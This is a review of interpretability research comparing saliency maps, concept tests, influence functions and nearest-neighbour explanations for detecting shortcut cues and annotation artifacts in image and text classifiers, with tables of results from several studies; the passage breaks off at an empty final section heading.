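Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heatmap: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three measures use this index:

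- The known-signal measure takes an image with the cue and compares the shortcut model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the cue and compares the shortcut model's heatmap with a clean model's. A high value is bad, because an auditor who never sees the cue gets no hint of a problem.
- The false-alarm measure takes an image with the cue and compares the same two models. A high value is bad here too, because the clean model then looks as guilty as the shortcut model. A variant compares the clean model's heatmap with the ideal one.

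The table gives the results for the tag in hand radiographs.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Clean model against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps from all four methods mark the tag in the shortcut model, which would encourage an auditor who already suspects it. Guided backpropagation marks the tag best, but also comes closest to marking it in the clean model. This fits the method's resemblance to an edge detector, because a printed tag has sharp edges.

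For the dog photographs, the clean models' plain-gradient heatmaps matched the ideal "tag only" picture slightly better (0.76) than the shortcut models' did (0.71). With the other three methods, the shortcut models scored higher, but by no more than 0.07. A highlighted tag in such a photograph is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses it. An auditor would learn more by pasting the tag into other photographs and checking how the predictions change.

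The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning when the cue is absent from the image. This is clearly right for guided backpropagation, since the two models' heatmaps were nearly alike. For the other three methods, the heatmaps did differ, with only weak similarity on the paper's own scale. But two clean networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't include that baseline. An auditor also usually has no clean model for comparison.

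The blur was much harder to detect. The known-signal measure ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks and four methods. A second table in the same appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand radiographs, so I trust the exact blur figures less than those for the tag. Even if a heatmap perfectly marked the background, the auditor would still have to guess that the blur was the reason.

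They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the auditor supplies as a set of example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them, but it did not detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the auditor tested only sensible concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean models.

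An auditor could try to generate the concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Why a class-match score can miss the shortcut

For example-based explanations, Adebayo and colleagues applied influence functions to linear models trained to imitate the original networks. Each linear model took as input the representations from all of a network's layers, compressed to 1,000 numbers per image. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. This avoids much of the fragility of influence functions in deep networks, but the auditor is then explaining the linear model rather than the network itself. On 150 test images, the influence-function rankings were similar to those from representer points (a Spearman correlation of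 0.88) and TracIn (0.76).

To score the lists automatically, Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked training images that came from the query's true class, an idea borrowed from Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test. For all three cues, this share was higher for shortcut models than for clean ones when the query contained the cue. When the query lacked the cue, they found no significant difference. A higher share is usually taken to mean a better explanation, so they warn that the score may create false confidence in a faulty model.

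The way they planted the cue explains part of this. If all the pre-puberty training images have the tag and no others do, then "same class as the query" and "has a tag" describe exactly the same images. A class-match score of 100% is therefore possible whether the model relies on the bones or the tag. The score also doesn't show that every retrieved image has a tag, which a person looking at the images would notice.

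But looking at the images doesn't show whether the model relies on the tags either. A model trained on this data could recognize pre-puberty hands by their bones, and its list would still be full of tags, because every image in the class has one. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor could paste the tag into an adult's radiograph and see whether pre-puberty hands now fill the top of the list. If only part of the class has the tag, she could compare the share of tagged images in the list with their share in the class. For example, if half the class has tags but 19 of the top 20 images do, that would be a strong lead, which she could confirm by pasting or removing tags.

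The negative result for influence functions is therefore weaker than the one for heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a class-match score can't warn an auditor about an unknown cue, but we can infer less from this about what she might notice by looking at the retrieved images. They tested that separately in a study with people.

### Two hundred people rate a model

The 200 participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings, and an asterisk marks results reported as statistically significant.

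| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that was given TCAV scores and a warning had a median that amounts to rejecting the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had no warning.

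The ratings for influence functions support that conclusion most clearly. The median was 3 for clean and faulty models alike, with or without a warning, so the retrieved images left people lukewarm about all of the models. SmoothGrad did a little better. Its users gave the clean model a 4 and the shortcut model a 3, with or without a warning. This difference is in the right direction, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

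I would not make much of a one-point difference, though. People who had a warning but no explanation gave the shortcut model a higher median rating than the clean one. Detecting the shortcut would hardly have raised their ratings, so this gap suggests how much the medians might move by chance. The rating also combines several judgments. A participant might notice the cue and still recommend the model because its predictions look accurate, or mark it down because the heatmaps look messy.

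### Replacing the person with a trained classifier

People might miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't recognize the trace. To separate these possibilities, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the person with a classifier trained to predict whether a single explanation came from a shortcut model or a clean one.

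The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell\approx 1-D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{shortcut}},P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $P_{\text{shortcut}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation, so the reported score is simply their accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike the structural similarity index, accuracy has the same meaning for a heatmap and for a set of training images.

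For each planted cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. The cues were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The shortcut and clean models had to recognize shapes in two artificial datasets: dSprites, which has flat white shapes on black, and 3dshapes, which has solid objects in a coloured room. They used integrated gradients to produce the heatmaps and the checkpoint version of TracIn to select the training examples.

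The table gives the classifier's accuracy on all test images, then on the hardest subset, which consists of images that lack the cue and belong to classes whose training images never had it.

| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps, all | TracIn, all | Heatmaps, hardest | TracIn, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.590 | 0.860 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.689 | 0.829 |
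| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.610 | 0.707 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 1.00 | 0.615 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.997 | 0.844 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.984 | 0.645 |

Example-based and feature-based explanations both beat guessing in every case, even on images unrelated to the shortcut. TracIn did better on dSprites, and heatmaps did better on 3dshapes.

Cardozo and colleagues attribute the reversal only to the dataset and the task. I suspect much of it comes from the backgrounds. Integrated gradients with the usual black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero, so most of a dSprites heatmap is blank whatever the model has learned. In 3dshapes the walls and floor have colours, so the square's corner gets a nonzero score even when the square is absent. This would explain why the heatmaps' accuracy on the hardest images rose from about 0.6 to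 nearly 1.

TracIn's weaker results on 3dshapes may have a similar cause. The classifier has to detect the cue in the retrieved training images, and a small square is harder to spot in a colourful room than on a black background. The stripe is larger, and TracIn did almost as well with it as on dSprites. Neither guess has been tested, but if they are right, the ranking depends on the images as much as on the methods, so results on either dataset may not predict which method will work better on radiographs.

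An experiment with artificial explanations makes the heatmap results more surprising. Cardozo and colleagues made ideal heatmaps marking the stripe, or the place where it should have been, whenever a shortcut model would have used it. With these, the classifier's accuracy was 0.823 overall but 0.492 on the hardest images, no better than guessing, because an ideal heatmap for those images looks the same for both kinds of model. The classifier was far more accurate with the real heatmaps on 3dshapes. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the classifier must have used something other than a bright mark on the cue.

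The same experiment is evidence against the measures based on structural similarity. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The trained classifier's accuracy on the noise was 0.512.

### Information that people can't use

The two papers' results are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other and Cardozo and colleagues present theirs as a reply. Adebayo and colleagues found that people shown an explanation don't reliably reject a shortcut model. Cardozo and colleagues found that the explanation differs in ways a classifier can learn, but they add that a person looking at the 3dshapes heatmaps would see no obvious sign of it.

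The classifier has a large advantage over the auditor because it was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labeled with the correct answer. All the shortcut models among them used the same cue as in the test, whereas a person looking at the heatmap does not know the shortcut in advance. An auditor who could train 70 models to rely on a corner square must already suspect corner squares, and she could instead paste one into a few hundred images and measure the spurious score in minutes.

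The classifier may also detect a side effect of the training data instead of the shortcut itself, since networks trained on different images differ in many small ways. Cardozo and colleagues tested images where they could see no reason for the two kinds of model to differ, and found above-chance accuracy even for a method that extracts concepts from the network's activations. They suggest that a shortcut in one class changes the features a network learns for other classes. That is plausible, but it would make it hard to identify a specific cue from the classifier's results.

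A more useful detector would recognize cues that were absent from its training data. One could train it on models with tags, stripes and borders, then test it on models with blur. The published scores come from training and testing on the same cue, so they don't show whether a detector can recognize new ones.

### When the query doesn't contain the cue

Example-based methods have an advantage when a model makes errors because a shortcut feature is missing. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep images in the training set but not in the test set. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows.

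For one of these errors, the training images with the highest gradient cosine showed sheep with the red square, which suggests that the square contributed to the error. A Grad-CAM heatmap for the same error mainly highlighted the sheep, so an auditor who saw only the heatmap might conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but confused two similar animals.

Bacha and George then applied their hybrid method, training-feature attribution, to find out which part of those images mattered. It takes the cosine between the query's gradient $g_t$ and the training example's gradient $g_i$, and differentiates it with respect to the pixels of the training image:

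$$\nabla_{x_i}\cos(g_t,g_i).$$

The result is a heatmap of the training image, smoothed by averaging over noisy copies, and it marked the red square. Influence functions, also tried for the first step, returned unusual images that were hard to interpret.

This example clearly shows a limit of heatmaps of the query. The square wasn't in the picture, so no heatmap could mark it, just as the toy model's tag score was zero for an untagged horse. But the example covers only one query and one saliency method, and the query is the least favourable possible for saliency. A fairer comparison would use a heatmap of an image that contains the square, preferably a cow with the square pasted in. Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal results suggest that most methods would mark it.

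There is some direct evidence that the choice of query image matters. *ViG-Bias* (2024) measured how far Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped the hair and the face in celebrity photographs, for a model meant to recognize blond hair. The heatmaps overlapped the face, the misleading cue, significantly more in photographs that broke the usual link between the cue and the label. An auditor using saliency maps should therefore start with images that break the suspected pattern.

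A feature method can attribute a prediction to something absent from the image if the auditor picks the right baseline. With integrated gradients, the baseline could be the same sheep image with a red square added in the corner. The corner pixels would then differ between the two images and could receive a score. But the auditor would have to know about the square to add it, and she learned about it from the training images.

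In a second experiment, Bacha and George varied how common the cue was. They used three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and cars) and added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, in 17 steps. As the share rose, the network began to classify ships with the square as dogs. It still recognized dogs without the square until nearly all the training images of dogs had one. Testing only on images of dogs without the square would have missed the shortcut over most of that range.

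The hybrid heatmaps followed the same trend. For five ships with the square at each step, Bacha and George found the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer and took the top 10% of pixels in each heatmap. The share of those pixels inside the square rose as the square became more common. But these queries contained the cue, so an ordinary heatmap of the ship might have revealed it with less work. The experiment confirms that the hybrid can locate a shortcut in the training data, but not that it does so earlier or more reliably than saliency.

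They also checked whether the marked pixels matter for learning. They took CIFAR-10 images that the network had not trained on, kept only the 20% of pixels with the highest scores, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the query fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically significant. A single training step is a much weaker test than retraining, but the results suggest that the heatmaps carry information about the training images.

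### Searching with a box around the object

Spectral relevance analysis, which clusters heatmaps, can find a cue that nobody has named if the cue stays in about the same place. A newer approach, from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the cue to stay in place but needs a box around the object in each image. The paper assumes that a model has probably learned a shortcut if the most important part of an image lies outside the box.

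A standard vision transformer cuts an image into 196 square patches, or tokens. Because it can process any number of tokens, one can delete a patch outright instead of painting it grey, and this avoids confusing the model with an unnatural grey square. If $\hat y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ its confidence without patch $k$, the patch scores

$$\delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

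Kang and colleagues divide the highest score outside the box around the object by the highest score inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch isn't on the object. A second version of the index uses average scores and is better suited to cues that cover a large area, such as a background.

In several ImageNet models, the method found classes where predictions for many images depended heavily on something outside the box. Watermarks and backgrounds were common sources. Networks with the same architecture but different training differed a great deal in how much they relied on such cues, so an auditor can't assume that a clean result for one version of a model holds for the next.

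This method comes closer to an open search than anything Adebayo and colleagues tested, since nobody has to name the cue. But a tag printed across the object counts as legitimate because it falls inside the box. Deleting one patch at a time can also miss a cue that spans several patches or duplicates another cue. And relying on a patch outside the box isn't always a fault, because water is reasonable evidence for a boat if the model will only see boats on water.

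### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is the largest direct comparison of the two kinds of explanation. In it, 320 members of the public saw an image, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Half the participants worked on ImageNet photographs and half on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. The images included ordinary ones that the network got right or wrong, and adversarial ones, which have tiny changes designed to fool it.

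Each person saw one type of explanation throughout, or only the confidence score. One heatmap came from Grad-CAM and another from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. A third heatmap marked the most eye-catching object without using the network. The example-based explanation showed the three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class.

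The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "all" columns include adversarial images. The "model wrong" columns cover only ordinary images that the network misclassified, and come from the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*.

| Explanation | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, model wrong | Dogs, all | Dogs, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 41.7 |
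| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 32.5 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 46.2 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the eye-catching-object map. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because the neighbours can provide a contrast with the image being classified. When the network mislabelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours were real lorikeets, whose colours are clearly different. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label.

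On dog images, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. Most people can't tell an Eskimo dog from a malamute, so three pictures of malamutes seem to support the label "malamute" even when the dog is an Eskimo dog. On ordinary images, people who saw neighbours accepted 73.4% of the labels, compared with 66.7% for people who saw only the network's confidence. People shown a map of eye-catching objects scored best on images the network got wrong, apparently because the poor heatmaps made them suspicious.

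The mix of images also affects the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues included equal numbers of right and wrong labels among the ordinary images. Reweighting those images to match how often each type occurs in ImageNet gives an accuracy of about 88.8% with Grad-CAM and 88.2% with neighbours, so neighbours lose their advantage. On dogs, the same reweighting gives the highest accuracy with neighbours, 82.9%, mostly because people who accept nearly every label do well when most labels are right. The "model wrong" columns are the relevant ones for an auditor, who is looking for mistakes.

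Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. This agrees with the main result, but with groups this small the gap could be chance. It still suggests that technical knowledge doesn't make up for the heatmaps' weaknesses.

Judging one prediction is a different task from finding a shortcut. Suppose a network correctly labels a tagged photograph "horse", and the three neighbours are also tagged photographs of horses. A participant can get full marks by answering "correct" without noticing the tag. The neighbours may even make the tag harder to notice, because they make the prediction look well supported. The study is good evidence about which explanation helps people check a label, but it doesn't show which one would help an auditor find the rule behind the label.

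### User studies closer to an audit

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that null results, and even harmful effects, were common. The maps helped more often when people had to assess the model, for example by predicting its output or detecting a bias, than when they had to classify the image. When people assessed the model, the maps mostly helped only in cases where the model was wrong. The choice of saliency method made little difference.

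An audit for shortcuts assesses the model, so Nguyen and colleagues' results may understate how much heatmaps would help in an audit, but the gains are still likely to be small. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Everyone saw 12 similar training images, chosen by nearest-neighbour search, and the network's output for each. Half also saw LRP heatmaps of those images.

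People who saw heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The comparison tests the effect of adding heatmaps to neighbours, which is roughly how an auditor with access to the training data would use them. The heatmaps led people to mention the highlighted features, but this helped only a little in predicting what the network would do next.

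The best-known success of heatmaps with human users involved a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted it less after they saw explanations. As Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, the classifier only chose between two classes, and its bias was obvious. Participants also saw the explanations only after judging the same predictions without them, so one can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of judging the predictions a second time.

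*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a stricter version of the husky and wolf experiment. Participants studied images alongside the model's predictions, then tried to predict its decisions. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps of what naturally catches the eye in an image, which were unrelated to the model. In the same set of experiments, such maps could make people worse at predicting the model's decisions than seeing no map.

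Most of the evidence above lacks a control of this kind, but an organization could easily add one when testing whether explanations help its own auditors. It could also copy the task from a study by Achtibat and colleagues, described in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Participants saw explanations from two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use the borders of the images, and had to say whether a bias had affected the prediction. For an audit, participants should also have to name the cue, because they can't tell which images to fix if they only know that a bias exists.

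## Finding annotation artifacts in text classifiers

Some annotation artifacts are words. For example, online film reviews often contain a rating such as 8/10, and a model that should predict a review's sentiment from its text can learn to rely on the rating instead.

Other artifacts are relations between words. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In MNLI, a large training set for this task, the premise tends to entail the hypothesis when the two share many words, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. The test set HANS exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it.

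*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) calls artifacts "granular" if they are words and "abstract" if they are relations. Highlighting words works much better for granular artifacts. Suppose a model's entailment score is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The banker pair scores 4/4. Deleting any one word from the hypothesis leaves 3/3, so an occlusion test gives each of those words zero importance. Deleting "the", "tall", "banker" or "is" from the premise lowers the score to 3/4. The heatmap therefore marks four ordinary words in the premise and nothing in the hypothesis. It is correct, but few people would guess from it that the model counts shared words.

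### Finding a planted word

Even a single-word artifact can be hard to find, because saliency methods disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which one method gives the name "Eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling score, all for the same BERT model.

To find out which methods to trust, they planted invented tokens in three datasets: short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full-length reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. In the simplest version, one token decides the label. In the second, the token decides the label only if another planted token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label, and neither predicts it alone. The second and third versions resemble real ratings, since a "3" signals a bad review only when "out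 of 10" follows it.

Models trained on the altered data classified at least 99.7% of the planted test examples correctly, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data, so the planted tokens determined the label. Precision is the share of a method's top-scoring tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows precision for the IMDB reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

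| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
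| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A model represents each token $j$ as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_j$. The gradient for a token is therefore also a list, which the auditor has to reduce to a single score. The gradient's length, $\lVert\nabla_{e_j}S\rVert_2$, worked very well on BERT, but the mean of its entries, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, worked badly. Because the length is never negative, it doesn't show which label a word supports.

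For integrated gradients, the baseline mattered far more than the number of steps. On BERT, replacing the all-zero baseline with the mask token raised precision on the single-token IMDB shortcut from 0.59 to 0.99. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

No method was best for both networks, and success with one token didn't guarantee success with two. An auditor can repeat the experiment on her own model and data before choosing a method. But invented tokens are an easy case because they have no other meaning. Each result also comes from a single training run.

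### Influence functions on sentiment and inference

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) compared influence functions with word saliency, computed as gradient times input, on sentiment analysis and natural language inference. They trained one BERT model on 10,000 SST-2 examples and another on 10,000 MNLI pairs, whose labels they reduced to "entailment" and "non-entailment".

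They first retrained the model without the 10% of training examples scored as most supportive of a prediction. This lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and left it almost unchanged for inference. The scores therefore identified groups of examples that mattered to the prediction, at least at this coarse level.

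Next they checked whether the two kinds of explanation agreed. Training examples that contained the query's most salient word tended to have more influence in the sentiment task but less in the inference task. They also deleted a word from the query and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed on the list. For sentiment, as expected, fewer stayed after they deleted the word that most supported the prediction (65%) than after they deleted a word of middling saliency (84%). For inference, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction disrupted the list most, and only 33% stayed.

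Han and colleagues suggest that influence functions may suit natural language inference better because the answer depends on interactions between words. That is plausible, but disagreement between influence functions and gradient times input doesn't by itself show which method is wrong. Gradient times input is also a weak choice for BERT. In the planted-token tests on SST-2, it ranked the single deciding token first only 29% of the time. A better saliency score might have agreed more closely with the influence functions, or disagreed with them in both tasks.

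The retrieved examples are stronger evidence. One HANS query paired "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly predicted "entailment". The most influential training pairs did not involve managers or passive verbs. In one, the hypothesis repeated the premise word for word, and in others it rearranged the premise's words. The model may therefore have matched words instead of identifying who encouraged whom.

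To measure this, they fitted a curve to each query's results,

$$o_i\approx aI_i^2+bI_i+c,$$

where $o_i$ is the share of words that overlap in training pair $i$ and $I_i$ is its influence score. A large positive $a$ means that overlap is high at both ends of the ranking, among the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents. The average $a$ was about $3.3\times10^{-3}$ for HANS queries and $0.65\times10^{-3}$ for ordinary MNLI queries.

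The coefficient shows that overlap is common among influential examples, but it can't show when overlap decided the answer. It was nearly the same for HANS queries that the model labelled "entailment" (3.28 × 10⁻³) and "non-entailment" (3.30 × 10⁻³), although the shortcut favours "entailment". Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detected the overlap in both cases. The values could also be similar because queries with complete overlap resemble training pairs with high overlap.

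They also inserted "not" into entailed hypotheses. The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They interpret this as competition between two artifacts, since negation tends to go with non-entailment. But the added words weren't in the premise, so the hypotheses no longer overlapped with it completely, which may explain part of the fall. They also caution that finding an artifact in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. This caution applies to every example-based method.

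### Cheaper methods on the same problem

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes per query to compute influence functions, even with a reduced training set. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether nearest neighbours or representer points would work as well. Computing influence over the top five layers of BERT took them about five minutes per query. Using only the last layer took under 0.01 seconds and ranked examples similarly. Nearest neighbours took under 0.0001 seconds. At these speeds, processing all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences would take about six days with five-layer influence functions and less than a fifth of a second with nearest neighbours.

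The rankings from nearest neighbours correlated only modestly with those from gradient-based methods, so nearest neighbours does not approximate them. The table compares the last-layer versions of the methods on natural language inference. The first column gives the average word overlap in the top-ranked training pair for HANS queries that the model wrongly called "entailment". The second gives the average fall in the predicted probability for ordinary MNLI queries after retraining without the top 500 of 10,000 examples. The third shows how often the method ranked a training example first when that same example was the query.

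| Method | Overlap in top pair | Fall after removing 500 | Finds the query itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 | 0.029 | |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 0.56 | 0.266 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 0.56 | 0.306 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours, dot product | 0.44 | 0.273 | 1.3% |
| Representer points | 0.43 | 0.230 | 0% |
| Influence functions | 0.43 | 0.407 | 0% |
| RelatIF | 0.55 | 0.347 | 92.5% |
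| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.446 | 0% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.279 | 92.5% |

Nearest neighbours and the normalized gradient methods found pairs with more overlap. Influence functions, representer points and the gradient dot product did little better than chance, probably because the same badly fitted examples ranked highest for every query, which would also explain why these methods almost never found the query itself. The advantage of nearest neighbours came from using the trained model's own representations. Similarity measured with a general-purpose sentence encoder gave an overlap of 0.39, no better than random.

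The methods rank differently in the removal column. The two with the largest effect, the gradient dot product and influence functions, were among the worst at finding overlap. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the removal test used ordinary queries, on which overlap may matter less. A direct test would be to remove the retrieved high-overlap pairs, retrain the model, and check whether it makes fewer errors on HANS.

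It is also puzzling that influence functions exposed the overlap for Han and colleagues but not here. Han and colleagues looked at both ends of the ranking and used the last four layers of BERT, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at the top of the list and used one layer. The choice of layer may matter. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that scores from late layers overestimate influence because of a cancellation effect, and proposes using the word embeddings, the first layer, with TracIn. An example's gradient there is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so the dot product reduces to a sum over shared words:

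$$\sum_{w\in x_i\cap x_t}\nabla_{e_w}L_i\cdot\nabla_{e_w}L_t .$$

Each term measures how much one shared word contributed to the score, so the score can be broken down word by word. An overlap artifact is harder to capture this way, because the words within each of two pairs can overlap heavily even if the pairs have no words in common.

### Marking words in the training examples

The same four researchers developed training-feature attribution for text. The hybrid method applies feature attribution to the influence score itself. If $I(x_i,x_t)$ is the influence or similarity of training text $x_i$ for query $x_t$, a gradient version scores word $j$ of the training text using

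$$\nabla_{e_j}I(x_i,x_t).$$

Bacha and George later applied the same idea to pixels. For text, it forms part of a four-step procedure:

1. Build a validation set, either an ordinary held-out sample or a small collection of difficult cases.
2. Run feature attribution, example-based methods and the hybrid on it.
3. Look for patterns. For words, pool the top-scoring ones over many examples and rank them by frequency. For relations, read the highlighted training examples.
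4. Edit inputs to check whether the suspected artifact changes the predictions.

For the pooling step, an auditor can count how often each word is the top word in an influential training example. She can instead train a simple classifier to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential by their words, then look at the words with the largest weights.

The researchers tested two known artifacts. For the first, they trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews and used 100 test reviews that each contained a rating. A method succeeded if its top five words included a number from 1 to 10. For the second, they used 1,000 HANS examples and looked at those the model wrongly labeled "entailment". A method succeeded if the top-scoring word of the retrieved training pair occurred in both premise and hypothesis.

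| Method | Rating found | Shared word marked |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient | 64% | |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | |
| RelatIF alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Nearest neighbours + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Nearest neighbours + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Nearest neighbours + word classifier | 99% | |
| RelatIF + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
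| RelatIF + word classifier | 48% | |

The best hybrids clearly beat saliency on ratings, but three of the six did no better than integrated gradients alone. The word classifier was in both the best hybrid and the worst, so an auditor couldn't have predicted which combination to choose. The 0% for RelatIF alone is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because an example-based method ranks texts rather than words, and the retrieved reviews may still have contained ratings.

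Part of the hybrid's lead could come from poor settings for the saliency methods. Bastings and colleagues point out that the researchers averaged the entries of each gradient, the choice that did badly on BERT. They blame this averaging for an accuracy of only 12% to 13% in an experiment with planted single words.

The hybrid should help most on HANS. Every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so even a perfect heatmap of the query could highlight every word without showing that the model relies on overlap. Training pairs also contain words that the premise and hypothesis don't share, so highlights that fall only on shared words are informative. Nearest neighbours worked about twice as well as RelatIF as the first stage. However, the measure favours methods that retrieve high-overlap pairs, because more of the words in those pairs are shared to begin with. It also doesn't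 test whether a person who saw the highlights would suspect overlap.

The researchers then looked for previously unreported artifacts in a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They could not identify any from the influential examples alone. Pooled saliency scores for misclassified tweets, excluding known terms of abuse, highlighted "you", "the" and several punctuation marks. The hybrid method highlighted "@", "!", "white", "trash", "you" and "is".

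By reading training examples from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the researchers noticed two questions with the same form but unrelated subjects. The query asked whether veterinary science is the same as veterinary medicine, and the top training example asked whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. The word classifier then ranked "same" among its ten highest-weighted words for half of the test questions that contained the word.

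### Checking a suspicion by editing the input

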